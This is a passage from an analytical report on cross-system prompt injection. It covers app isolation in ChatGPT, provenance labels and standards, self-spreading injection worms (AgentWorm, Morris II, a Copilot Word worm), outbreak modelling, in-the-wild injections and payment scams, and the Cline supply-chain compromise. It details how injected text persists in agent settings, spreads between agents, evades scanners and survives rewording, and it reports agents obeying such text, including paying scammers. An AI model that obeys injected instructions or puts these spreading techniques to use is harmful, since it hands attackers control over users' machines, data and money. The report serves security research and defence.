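ChatGPT already uses the browser's same-origin policy. An app's interface runs in a frame with a different origin from the main ChatGPT page, so the policy keeps the two apart. This separation holds during the hotel attack, but the malicious app sends a message through the function that OpenAI provides, and the message reaches the model without any further separation.

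A language model can also weaken security rules that used to work. McHugh and colleagues describe a prompt that led the DeepSeek chatbot to include a script in its answer. The website displayed the answer as its own content, so the browser ran the script with the site's authority, exposing the user's login token. Many developer tools treat connections from the computer they run on as safe. In the newsletter *THE PROMPT for Microsoft Security*, microsoftdefender describes a technique called AutoJack, in which an attacker exploits this trust through an agent that reaches a local MCP connection and starts programs on the machine.

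Ordinary web security could deal with both. DeepSeek's website could treat the model's output as untrusted, and the developer tools could require a password. The comparison fails at a more basic point, because an operating system can carry a message between two apps without interpreting it, but a model has to read an app's reply to use it, and the reply can influence the model as soon as the model reads it. Måløy compares this to running an untrusted program to find out whether it is safe to run.

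Wang and colleagues believe some risk would remain even if every app had its own context, because each app's results would have to return to the main conversation and a model would have to judge whether the text was safe. They conclude that no known technique can remove this risk.

That conclusion is right for free text but too strong for data with a fixed format. A flight app could return a flight number, a date and a time, and ordinary software could check the format of each before passing it to the model. An attacker might still supply the wrong date, but would have nowhere to write an instruction about hotels. Isolation between AI systems could therefore be quite strong for bookings and payments, and would be weakest for summaries, advice and correspondence, where the user wants the text itself.

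### What the common rules would require

Wang and colleagues want three changes to ChatGPT:

- Every item in the context would carry a record of its source, and OpenAI would train the model to respect it.
- Each app would have its own part of the context, closed to other apps unless the user opened it.
- Apps would declare which other apps they wanted to affect, and the user would approve this when the need arose. The default would be no access.

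OpenAI would have to revise its training, its developer kit, its store review and the ChatGPT interface. Users would also lose some convenience, since someone who asked for a flight and then a calendar entry might have to approve the transfer between the two apps.

For content that moves between products, Måløy proposes that documents written with AI include a record of their sources and the changes the model made. Telepolis notes that this would help a company trace an infection afterwards but would not prevent one. Prevention would need software that reads the record and refuses to act on text from the wrong source.

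Such a record could be false, so the product that writes it would probably have to sign it cryptographically. A signature shows which product made a document and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the contents are accurate. In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot itself halved the figures in the report, so its signature on the result would have been valid.

Labels that travel with text would also spread distrust quickly. Suppose an assistant drafts each document from five sources, and one source in ten contains some outside text. If one such source makes a draft untrusted, and the sources are independent, the share of untrusted drafts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If people then draft new documents from five of those, the share rises to 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. These numbers are only illustrative because real documents share sources, but nearly all of a company's documents could soon be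 labeled untrusted.

It would then need ways to restore trust, such as having a person review a document or extracting only certain fields from it. Each would give attackers a new target. The companies would also have to agree on them, since a label means little if one product restores trust after a careful review and another after a quick automatic scan.

Extension stores could check tools before listing them and again whenever a description changes. This would make it harder for a tool's owner to swap the description after approval. It would help less with ChatGPT apps that assemble their messages while running.

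Vendors could also share incident reports that describe the whole path of an injection. A CVE usually describes a flaw in a particular product, but when Jira stores a ticket and Cursor follows the instructions in it, the flaw might be in either product, both or neither. A report that named every system on the path would help the makers of each one recognise their part.

Finally, protocols could carry the labels. Both MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 to connect agents to one another, would need a standard way to mark where a piece of text came from. Authentication wouldn't do this, because it only proves the identity of the system at the other end. It would stop another system from posing as a company's travel agent, but the real travel agent could still pass on an injection it had read on a web page.

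### What standards bodies have adopted

OWASP published its list of AI agent risks in December 2025, and several of the ten entries concern connections between systems. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises them. Supply chain vulnerabilities cover compromised tools, plugins and agents. Memory and context poisoning covers stored material that influences an agent later. Insecure communication between agents covers messages an attacker can forge or inject into. OWASP illustrates the entries with attacks on different companies' products, including GitHub's MCP server and Gemini's memory.

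The OWASP list gives security teams a common vocabulary, and it is good evidence that practitioners now regard these as problems in their own right. However, OWASP can't require anyone to follow the list, which ranks risks without specifying how two products should exchange a trust label.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been at an earlier stage. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on securing AI agents, including against indirect prompt injection. The following month, it announced an initiative on agent standards. These steps could lead to standards but did not set any.

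The maintainers of the protocols have made more concrete changes, mostly about identity. The June 2025 revision of MCP requires an application to specify which server an access token is for, which makes it harder for a malicious server to obtain a token and use it elsewhere. Under the specification, applications are also supposed to distrust a tool's annotations, such as a claim that it only reads data, unless they trust the server. In July 2025, A2A added a way for agents to sign the "cards" that describe them. These three changes help a system establish what it is connected to, but none of them tracks where the text in a reply originally came from.

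Individual companies can adopt the same principles internally. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) requires a memory to reflect the user's legitimate intent and carry metadata about its source before a system stores it. It also has deterministic software control access to memories, because "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary." If Microsoft applies these rules consistently, they should limit the spread of injections through its own products, but they don't bind the makers of other products that exchange text with Copilot.

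### Excuses, delays and better models

Calling XPIA an ecosystem problem can give each vendor an excuse to wait for the others before making repairs that are its own responsibility. Several of the repairs described above needed no one else's agreement. OpenAI could remove the undocumented options, ServiceNow could choose safer defaults for its agents, and Microsoft could try to protect Outlook users without depending on an optional flag.

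Supporters can reply that common rules make responsibility clearer. At present, a developer whose product drops a trust label breaks no rule, because the industry has not agreed on a label. With a standard, customers could ask whether a product complied and put the answer in a contract. Vendors also don't all have to wait for a committee. The same-origin policy began as a feature of one company's browser, and other browser makers then adopted it. A platform as large as ChatGPT could probably set a similar example.

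A harder problem for this view is that standards usually take years, while ChatGPT's store grew more than sevenfold in five months. By the time companies agree on a label, many of the products it was meant for may have changed or disappeared. But waiting makes the change harder, since isolation might break each new app that relies on a shared context. This favours starting with a few simple rules, such as a field for the original source of a text, and leaving finer distinctions for later.

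The most serious objection, from the model-first side, is that labels, permissions and reviews may be hard to justify if models learn to ignore injected instructions almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra already comes close to that in OpenAI's own tests. Måløy's attack still worked after an upgrade to GPT-5.5 and also worked on GPT-5.6, but those results date from July, before Astra's release, so they can't show how Astra would respond.

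Better models would reduce the need for common rules but would also benefit from them. Even a model that always obeys the right people can search for hotels in the wrong city if its context doesn't show who is speaking. Labels would supply that information, and a more capable model would make better use of them.

Schneier's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* argues that people's resistance to manipulation depends on group norms and institutions as well as good judgement. For example, fast-food restaurants train their workers to follow approval procedures. Such norms and institutions let people deal with strangers every day without assessing each one from scratch. AI systems made by different companies have few such arrangements.

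Resistance to instructions also doesn't protect against damage done earlier in the chain. A company might use the best model available, while one of its suppliers uses an older assistant that has already halved the figures in a quarterly report. The report may contain no instructions for the newer model to resist, only wrong numbers that look normal.

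## Does an injection spread from system to system by itself?

A report with halved figures can mislead the next company's assistant, but the injection may not spread any further. It spreads only if the report also carries instructions that lead the next system to copy them into its own output. Researchers call such text a worm, after the programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. It spreads through models that follow and repeat it, unlike malware that uses a language model to find and exploit software flaws.

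### What self-spreading requires

Four things have to happen at each system on the path:

1. A model reads the text and follows it.
2. The system stores the text, or something derived from it, in a persistent carrier.
3. A model reads the carrier again later, often in a new session.
4. The system sends the text on in a form that still works.

The first three steps resemble the stored injections that succeeded in 41.9% of attempts in the experiments on agents' memory and files. The fourth step makes the text a worm. It can be the hardest step because models tend to reword the text they pass on.

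In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) changed one agent's permissions to test storing and sending the attacker's text separately. The agent stored the text but could not pass it on when messaging was switched off, and it passed the text on but did not keep it when file writing was switched off. So the injection can spread for a while without storage, as long as the agents are exchanging messages. Storage lets it survive a restart and resume spreading without the attacker.

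Two demonstrations in 2024 showed injected text spreading from one AI assistant or agent to another. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II, named after the 1988 internet worm. Its text spread between email assistants that search old messages for useful material. In Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's "Prompt Infection", the text passed from model to model through the messages that agents in one system send each other. Neither gave the attacker lasting control of an agent. In Morris II, for example, the influence ended once the assistant stopped retrieving the planted email.

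### AgentWorm

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements, from attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. OpenClaw gives a language model access to files, a web browser, the command line and more than 50 messaging platforms. The project's telemetry showed over 40,000 active copies in April 2026. OpenClaw agents can communicate with each other in group chats and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

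Each copy of OpenClaw keeps its standing instructions in ordinary text files and loads them into the system prompt at the start of every session. If an attacker's text gets into those files, OpenClaw loads it in every later session, and the model treats it as coming from the agent's owner.

Zhang and colleagues ran several unmodified copies on one machine and linked them through a simulated messaging channel. A script planted the attacker's text in the first agent's settings, and the agents then talked without human help. The affected agent used one of three routes to reach its target:

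- **Web page.** It shared a link to a page containing the text and got the target to copy the text into its settings.
- **Extension.** It recommended an extension from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and the extension's setup instructions added the text.
- **Direct message.** It sent the text itself and asked the target to adopt it.

The text also told the target to do one of three harmful tasks: collect details about the computer, waste its computing power, or fetch new instructions from an address the attacker controlled. The researchers counted a trial as a success only if the target stored the text, carried out the task after a restart, and then passed the text on when it received a routine message in a new channel.

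The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, 50 for each combination of route and task on each of five models.

| Model | Web page | Extension | Direct message | All routes | All routes, first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% | 46% |
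| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% | 22% |

Most of these models followed instructions from an extension much more often than instructions from a web page or another agent. GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super resisted instructions from the other two routes in about 60% of trials but followed the extension's nearly as often as the most compliant models did. The test setup may partly explain this difference, because Zhang and colleagues list "pre-installed skill packages" among the parts they scripted (OpenClaw calls its extensions skills). If the target did not have to decide whether to install the extension, the 82% average for this route omits a step where a real attack could fail.

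The last column shows how much the attack gained from repeated attempts. Each trial allowed up to three attempts of up to eight turns each. On the first attempt, the average success rate was about 46%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated conversation weakens a model's safety training, and they cite DeepSeek-V3.2, where the success rate rose from 54% to 78%. But they also attribute most of DeepSeek's failures to errors in reading its output, not to refusals, so some of the gain may have come from rerunning a step that had failed for technical reasons.

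They also claim that success depends entirely on the route and not on the harmful task, but their own numbers contradict this. Some models evidently do examine what they are asked to adopt. By direct message, GLM-5 accepted the information-gathering version in 62% of trials but the version that fetched new orders in only 16%. MiniMax-M2.5 accepted all three versions at least 94% of the time.

### Carriers that show no symptoms

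Zhang and colleagues use the term "asymptomatic carrier" for an agent that refuses to do the harmful task but still spreads the text. Kimi-K2.5 stored the text in 65% of trials, carried out the task in 48%, and passed the text on in 55%. It often recognised a dangerous command when it was due to run it, but the instruction to share the text looked like part of its normal duties.

Looking only for damage can miss an infected agent. An operator could check an agent for strange commands, find none, and leave it in a group chat, where it keeps passing the injected text to more vulnerable agents.

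In a separate test of 90 stored infections, the researchers restarted each agent five times, and no agent ever removed the injected text from its settings. The agents still carried out the attacker's task after 78% to 90% of restarts on average, depending on the route.

### How well the text survives each hop

To measure spread beyond the first target, Zhang and colleagues ran 90 chains of up to five hops, 30 for each route. The table gives the chance that an agent became affected once the agent before it in the chain was affected.

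| Route | Success per hop | Mean chain length, in hops |
|---|---|---|
| Direct message | 0.74 | 3.0 |
| Web page | 0.86 | 4.1 |
| Extension | 0.96 | 4.8 |

The difference comes from how each route copies the text. When an agent shares a link or recommends an extension, the next agent gets the full text from the same page or package. When an agent uses direct messages, it has to write the text out again, and models rephrase as they write. After a few hops, an order from a coordinator had become a suggestion from a peer, and the instructions about what to change had become vague. This happened even though the attack included a step for checking that the target had copied the text correctly.

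Rewording also helps the attacker, because a filter that looks for known text will miss the new versions. On the routes that copy the text more faithfully, every copy depends on one web page or one marketplace listing, so the host could stop further spread by that route by taking it down. Agents already affected would still have the text in their settings. The direct-message route has no such central point, but the injection stops spreading soonest there.

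These rates are probably at the high end, because the chains apparently ran on MiniMax-M2.5, the model that attacks succeeded against most often in the main test. It was the default model for the experiments, and Zhang and colleagues name no other for the chains.

### From a test network to a real one

Zhang and colleagues expect the attack to spread more slowly outside their test network. Real channels carry many other messages, which would make the attacker's text less prominent in the target's context. People in a group chat might notice one agent asking another to change its settings, and messaging platforms shorten or filter some messages. The test agents also ran with default settings, and an isolation setting that OpenClaw already offers stopped the attack completely.

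The choice of models limits the result too. Four of the five were among the ten most used with OpenClaw on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, so the test covers a real part of OpenClaw's use. But none of the five came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. GPT-6 Astra never followed the improper instructions on OpenAI's simulated message board, and a network of such agents might stop this attack at the first hop, but nobody has reported running AgentWorm against one.

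### Working through the outbreak model

If each hop can fail, any single chain will eventually break, but an outbreak can continue because one affected agent may pass the text to several others. Zhang and colleagues use a standard model from epidemiology to estimate how far an outbreak would spread. In this model, an agent can be affected again after someone cleans it up.

The model has three inputs:

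- k is the number of other agents that an affected agent contacts in each cycle.
- p is the chance that a contact succeeds.
- g is the chance that someone cleans up an affected agent in a given cycle.

In the long run, the share of agents affected at any time settles at:

1 − ln(1/(1 − g)) / ln(1 + kp)

For Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant of the five models, p is 0.40. Zhang and colleagues assume five contacts per cycle and 5% clean-up, so ln(1/0.95) is about 0.051 and ln(1 + 5 × 0.40) is about 1.099. The share is therefore 1 − 0.051/1.099, or about 95%. For MiniMax-M2.5, with a success rate of 84%, the share is about 97%. They project that a population of 40,000 agents would come close to that level in seven or eight cycles.

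These results depend heavily on the contact rate, which Zhang and colleagues assumed and did not measure. The condition for an outbreak is easy to derive. While nearly all agents are still unaffected, each affected agent adds kp new ones per cycle, which multiplies the number affected by 1 + kp. Clean-up then leaves a fraction 1 − g of them. The number grows only if

(1 + kp)(1 − g) > 1

which rearranges to

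kp > g/(1 − g).

With 5% clean-up, the right-hand side is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. If 40% of contacts succeed, the outbreak grows only if there are more than 0.053/0.40, or about 0.13, contacts per cycle. At 0.1 contacts per cycle, each cycle would multiply the number of affected agents by 1.04 × 0.95 = 0.988, so the outbreak would shrink slowly, halving about every 57 cycles, and eventually end.

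An agent with a 5% chance of clean-up per cycle stays affected for 20 cycles on average. At 0.1 contacts per cycle, it contacts two other agents before clean-up and converts an average of 0.8 of them, which is too few to replace itself. At five contacts per cycle, it contacts 100 and could convert 40.

The next table applies the formula to other contact rates, keeping success at 40% and clean-up at 5%. These are calculations, not observations.

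| Contacts per cycle | Long-run share of agents affected |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 1 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 0.2 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0% |

The assumed rate is therefore nearly 40 times what the outbreak needs. Zhang and colleagues describe five contacts as conservative, but each contact stands for a whole trial of up to three attempts, with eight turns each, so five contacts could mean 120 turns of conversation in one cycle. They also don't say how long a cycle lasts. An agent in a busy group chat might meet five new agents in an hour, while one that mostly answers its owner might not meet that many in a year.

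Other simplifications probably make the projection too high. In the model, any two agents are equally likely to meet, but real agents tend to deal with the same few contacts, who will soon all be affected. The model also treats an agent that has been cleaned up as being as vulnerable as before, but some operators would change their settings after an infection, and others would do so when they heard about one.

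On the other hand, p leaves out agents that pass the text on without carrying out the harmful task. Kimi-K2.5 passed the text on in 55% of trials, but p counts only the 40% in which it also carried out the task. Contacts are also unlikely to be spread evenly in a real network. A few agents that each belong to hundreds of channels could sustain an outbreak that would die out if every agent had the average number of contacts.

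At five contacts per cycle, even faster clean-up that reached half of all affected agents every cycle would leave between 37% and 58% of all agents affected in the long run, depending on the model. At one contact per cycle and the average success rate of 63%, the same clean-up rate would end the outbreak.

The formula also gives the resistance a model would need to stop an outbreak. With five contacts per cycle and 5% clean-up, the outbreak dies out only if fewer than about 1.05% of contacts succeed. Claude Opus 5's attack success rate of 0.2% for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark would end the outbreak, while its rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts would leave about 46% of agents affected. The benchmark's attacks weren't designed to copy themselves, so neither figure predicts how a real worm would spread. But the calculation shows that an outbreak may persist even at a low failure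 rate if agents are in constant contact.

### Spread between different frameworks

AgentWorm's main test involved many copies of the same program. Zhang and colleagues also tested Hermes Agent, a separate program from Nous Research that can use the same models and similar extensions. As protection, Hermes scans extensions against more than 65 rules before installation and loads an extension's full text only when a conversation calls for it.

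The scanner blocked the original attack every time, so the researchers wrote three new versions, all of which passed. With MiniMax-M2.5 as the model, the rewritten attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the extension route on OpenClaw. The two protections evidently helped, but the scanner never flagged the instructions for the agent to spread the text, which were in plain language.

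(The web-page route could not be tested, because Hermes refuses to open addresses on a private network. A real attacker would use a public address, so the refusal offers little reassurance.)

The result shows that two programs with separate code can have the same weakness, but not that the worm could move from one to the other by itself, because a person had to adapt the text in between.

Zha and Wang did demonstrate such a crossing. They studied three open-source agent frameworks, which they call A, B and C because the developers were still working on fixes. An automated tool traced how each framework's files reach the model's context and found 31 possible carriers: 11 in Framework A, 12 in B and 8 in C.

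The attack starts with one message from an ordinary account in a shared Slack or Telegram channel. An agent in the channel saves the text in a file that it checks on a schedule for work to do. At the next check, the agent's model reads the file and posts a message to the channel. Another agent there reads that message and saves the text in turn, without anyone having to do anything after the first message.

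The text spread for three hops in each of the three frameworks. It also spread for three hops along a chain of agents on different frameworks, without any changes to suit each one. In a further test, an affected agent with few permissions passed the text to one that could run commands, and the second agent used its own, greater permissions to carry out the attacker's instructions. ServiceNow's agents had the same problem, but there the platform chose the more privileged agent, while in this test a message in a shared channel was enough to reach it.

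These results show that such a chain is possible but give little evidence of how often it works. Zha and Wang report success for each framework without saying how many chains failed. They say that a whole group of connected agents could be compromised within minutes if the scheduled checks are frequent, but they don't report how long any chain took. They also report that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied 100% of the time, but not how many trials they ran. Both are small models that newer ones have surpassed.

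Zha and Wang's comparison of carriers is just as hard to use, because it gives no numbers. Of the 31 carriers, 26 put text in the user's part of the prompt and 5 put it in the system prompt. They describe compliance as "High" for the first group and "Lower" for the second. This is surprising at first, since OpenAI and others train models to give the system prompt more authority. Zha and Wang suggest that a model treats text in the user's part as a request to act on now and text in the system prompt as background, and that text near the end of the context has more influence. "Lower" may still be quite high, since AgentWorm's text ended up in the system prompt and that attack worked in most trials.

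Zha and Wang also tried to find text that would survive rewording. They had one model write candidate texts, a second summarise and paraphrase them as an agent would, and a third judge whether the results would still work. The selected texts kept more of their intent than ordinary ones, though often not their exact words. Without figures, it's unclear how much this would raise a direct message's success rate above AgentWorm's 0.74 per hop. But the finding suggests defenders should not count on paraphrase to end an outbreak, since an attacker can prepare for it.

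### Documents that people carry

In Håkon Måløy's attack, Copilot for Word copies hidden instructions from a source document into a new one, and the attack spreads through ordinary office work. The instructions are written in white text on a white background, so a person can't see them. Copilot removes the formatting before it reads the document, so the model receives the hidden text along with the rest.

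iTnews explains that Copilot may find the document while searching the user's OneDrive for relevant material, so the user doesn't have to choose it as a source. In *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, Joos (2026) gives the example of a market analysis from the internet that alters a company's financial report.

All four steps of self-spreading are present, but the spread depends on people. Copilot reads the text and writes it into a new file, and then someone has to save the file, share it and use it in another Copilot task. Opening or sharing a document was not enough to trigger the attack in Måløy's demonstration, according to *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* (2026), a post by the security software company Gridinsoft.

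Whether the text would keep spreading depends on how people reuse documents. As in the outbreak model, it would continue only if each affected document led, on average, to more than one new affected document before someone removed it. Most documents probably fall well short of that, because nobody drafts anything from them. A template or a standard set of figures could be reused in hundreds of documents, so an attacker would gain far more by reaching a source like that than by reaching an ordinary memo.

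The spread is slower when a person has to pass the text on, but the next reader also trusts the text more. In AgentWorm, one agent sends another a request to change its settings, which might look odd to anyone watching, whereas a report from a colleague looks like any other report. Even a careful reader might correct a wrong figure and still send the document on with the hidden instructions inside.

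Måløy's attack still worked after Copilot was upgraded to GPT-5.5, a closed model that was close to the best available at the time. AgentWorm's tests did not include a model of that kind. But neither iTnews nor CyberInsider reports a success rate, and Måløy has withheld his exact wording to protect users. So the demonstration shows that a recent closed model could pass the injected text on, but not how reliably it would do so over many documents.

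The Next Web reports that he considers it one of the first public demonstrations of an AI worm spreading through normal work in a mainstream office suite. Willison had seen plenty of hidden white text, including in job applications, but none designed to copy itself.

Måløy doubts that a separate detector would solve the problem. According to iTnews, he argues that a program able to recognise such a sophisticated attack would have to be about as capable as the model it protects, and so would face the same risk when it read the text. This is persuasive for a detector that has to judge what a document means. A worm also has to copy itself, though, and simple software could check a new document for invisible text or a long passage copied from one of its sources. An attacker could avoid an exact match by having the model reword the instructions each time, but AgentWorm's direct messages suggest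 that the instructions would then weaken as they spread.

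## How much of this happens outside the laboratory?

Researchers staged nearly all of the attacks described so far. Even EchoLeak, which worked against a product in everyday use, has no known victims. Reports of injections in ordinary use do exist, but many of them prove less than their headlines suggest. Such a report can show up to four things:

- **Planted:** someone put text meant to steer an AI system where one might find it.
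- **Read:** a system in real use took the text into its context.
- **Obeyed:** the system did what the text asked.
- **Reached a second system:** the behaviour of another, connected system changed as a result.

Anyone can find planted text by searching the web. Evidence that a system read or obeyed it is much scarcer, because usually only the system's user or operator can see what it did.

### Hostile text on public web pages

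In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Software first picked out pages containing phrases common in injections. Google's model Gemini then classified each passage by its purpose and by whether it looked out of place on its page, and people checked the results. The later steps were needed because most pages that contain these phrases are research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

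Many of the real injections were harmless. Some were jokes that told visiting AI systems to change their tone, and others asked them to include useful context in summaries. Some businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. One site sent AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading, presumably to keep them away. Google also found a few attempts to steal data, and several sites with commands meant to damage the user's machine. It gave an example of a command to delete files, which it thought was unlikely to work. It saw little sign of the more advanced data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

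Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But it published no counts, so it's hard to tell whether the increase is meaningful. A rise from 50 pages to 66 could easily be chance, while a rise from 5,000 to 6,600 almost certainly would not be. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots. A snapshot of 3 billion pages would contain about 50% more malicious pages than one of 2 billion, even if they were equally common in both.

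The search left out most social media because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or block crawlers. It could also miss injections with unusual wording. It covered only public pages, which is a more serious gap for cross-system attacks. The demonstrations against Copilot, Salesforce and ServiceNow used an email, a web form and a help-desk ticket, and no public archive contains a company's emails or tickets.

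In the same week, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten live web pages that the security company Forcepoint had found. One contains instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another contains instructions to delete what looks like a folder of backups. Others are much less alarming. A page with a request for a secret key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle. Another page has a request for a poem about corn, and another has instructions for AI systems to credit a named consultant, apparently the site's owner, and to keep mentioning cows.

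Sewani classifies the corn poem as part of a denial-of-service attack and concludes that indirect injection is "actively weaponized". He also writes that a real-world action follows in every case, but he doesn't show an agent following the injected instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several of the ten payloads as fairly innocuous, which seems right.

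Similar wording on several sites might come from organised tools, as Sewani thinks, or from people copying jokes and snippets of code from one another. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two studies and notes that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

Palo Alto Networks, another security company, had published twelve live cases on 3 March in *Fooling AI Agents*, a report by its Unit 42 team. The most elaborate is a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contains 24 separate injections, all apparently meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Someone clearly put work into this to make money, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad-checking system in real use.

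Unit 42 rates the severity of each case by what its author wanted rather than by the damage it caused, because defenders seldom see which injections succeed. A request for a company's contact details, addressed to AI systems in a copyright notice on a personal website, therefore counts as "critical", the highest rating.

News coverage sometimes ignores the difference between planting an injection and getting an agent to obey it. AI News (2026) reported that public web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed the warning to Google's researchers. Google's post doesn't document any hijacked agents, and the only model it mentions reading the injections is Gemini, which the researchers used to sort them for the study.

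### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

The injections with the clearest commercial use come from ordinary businesses. In February 2026, Microsoft described a practice it calls "AI recommendation poisoning", which works like this:

1. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website or sends a similar link by email.
2. A click opens the reader's own AI assistant with a prompt already filled in.
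3. The prompt asks for a summary of the page, and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
4. If the assistant saves this to its memory, it may favour the company in later conversations.

The reader gets the summary and has no obvious reason to check the assistant's memory. (Microsoft doesn't class these links as XPIA, but the saved memory is a persistent carrier all the same.)

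Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software lets a site add such buttons easily, and its makers advertise it as a way to get cited by AI systems. The most aggressive prompts tried to store whole passages of marketing copy.

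Microsoft's count shows that the links exist and that people send them. Microsoft gives its customers a way to search for employees who clicked one, but it doesn't report how many people did, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed. Its article illustrates the effect with an invented website and an invented executive who signs an expensive contract because of a poisoned recommendation. Microsoft also says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier.

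In the stored-injection experiments, planting a false fact usually worked, but changing an agent's preferences rarely did. "This company is a trusted source" is a preference presented as a fact, so its success rate could be anywhere between those two rates. Even a small bias could make a company money if enough people clicked, which may be why marketers adopted the technique without waiting for proof that it worked.

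### Scams that ask an agent to pay

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, goes further than the web searches because the security company tested live scam pages on real models. One page poses as documentation for programming software. Its makers pushed it up the search results so that an agent working on a coding problem might find it. The page contains hidden instructions for the agent to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, which is fake. It offers human visitors the same purchase.

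Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with no real money. It tested the agent with 26 models, and four of them paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler doesn't say how many times it tested each model, so some of the other 22 might have paid on another attempt.

The second scam imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tells AI systems that it is the official site. When Zscaler also showed the models the real site, none of them accepted the fake. Without the real site for comparison, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it in another. A reliable reference evidently helped a great deal, but an agent that finds a scam through a search engine may not have one.

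Text from a live criminal website can make an agent pay, at least when the agent has a payment tool and no limits. It is unknown whether any real agent has paid. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asks for, and Zscaler thinks the scammers may have used the same wallet in earlier scams.

Claims about the finding became stronger as it was repeated. Zscaler's own article describes the sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact". OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, then listed "financial losses" among the results. Anyone using that database to count losses would include one that Zscaler never documented.

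These reports also overlap. The page with the $5,000 request appears in both Sewani's article and Unit 42's. A running-shoe page from Unit 42's report is on Zscaler's list of sites connected to the licence-key scam. The three companies published similar findings within a few months, but they were partly looking at the same pages, so their reports don't fully count as independent confirmation.

### Tools for sale

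Criminals can also buy software that writes injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in late July 2026, describes tools sold on closed forums that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. The calendar version may be the most troublesome for users, because some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings would then read the hidden instructions without the user opening anything.

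Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts that an agent would process the hidden text in one of the PDFs as intended. It also says that most reports of prompt injection still come from research and that there is little exploitation in the wild. It guesses that criminals have little reason to change their methods while tricking people works so well. Proofpoint sells email security and would benefit from reporting a greater threat, so its assessment deserves some weight.

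Several reports on criminal AI tools followed in August. The injection tools described in Cybersecurity Dive and *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) are the ones Proofpoint had found, so the three reports are one piece of evidence. Cybersecurity Dive also covers MessiahGPT, which its sellers advertised in July as a program that writes malware. This is a different problem from XPIA because the criminals use their own AI system and don't need to inject anything into someone else's.

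Advertisements for such products show that sellers expect demand, but they are poor evidence of what the products can do. Rapid7 warns that outsiders have verified little about the abilities of GhostGPT, an earlier tool, or those of many similar tools.

### The compromise of Cline

In one case, an injection very probably worked against a real company and affected its users. Cline makes an AI coding tool that programmers can install from npm, a public store of software packages. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, gives the company's account. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructs the attacker's part from public records, with help from an AI investigation tool. Together they describe these events:

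1. On 21 December 2025, Cline set up an agent to sort the bug reports that people file on GitHub, where the company keeps its code. The agent used Claude and could run commands, and any GitHub user could file a report.
2. On 1 January, the security researcher Adnan Khan privately warned Cline that a bug report could carry an injection. Cline did not act on the warning. Khan had tested the attack on a public copy of the project, where other people could see it.
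3. On 28 January, an unknown user filed a bug report with an injection much like Khan's and closed it a few minutes later. The injection told the agent to install software that the user controlled.
4. According to Bargury, that software tampered with temporary files that Cline's release process also used. When the release process loaded them, it exposed the credentials for publishing Cline.
5. On 9 February, Khan published his findings. Cline removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working.
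6. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, the agent program from the AgentWorm tests. About eight hours passed before Cline replaced the package.

The damage was small. The rest of the package was identical to the previous release, and Cline says that nobody took any user data. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the versions of Cline built into code editors were unaffected. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, but the number of machines may be lower than the headline suggests, because one machine can download a package several times. Still, users got an agent they had never asked for, with wide access to their computers, and an attacker could have used the same token to deliver real malware.

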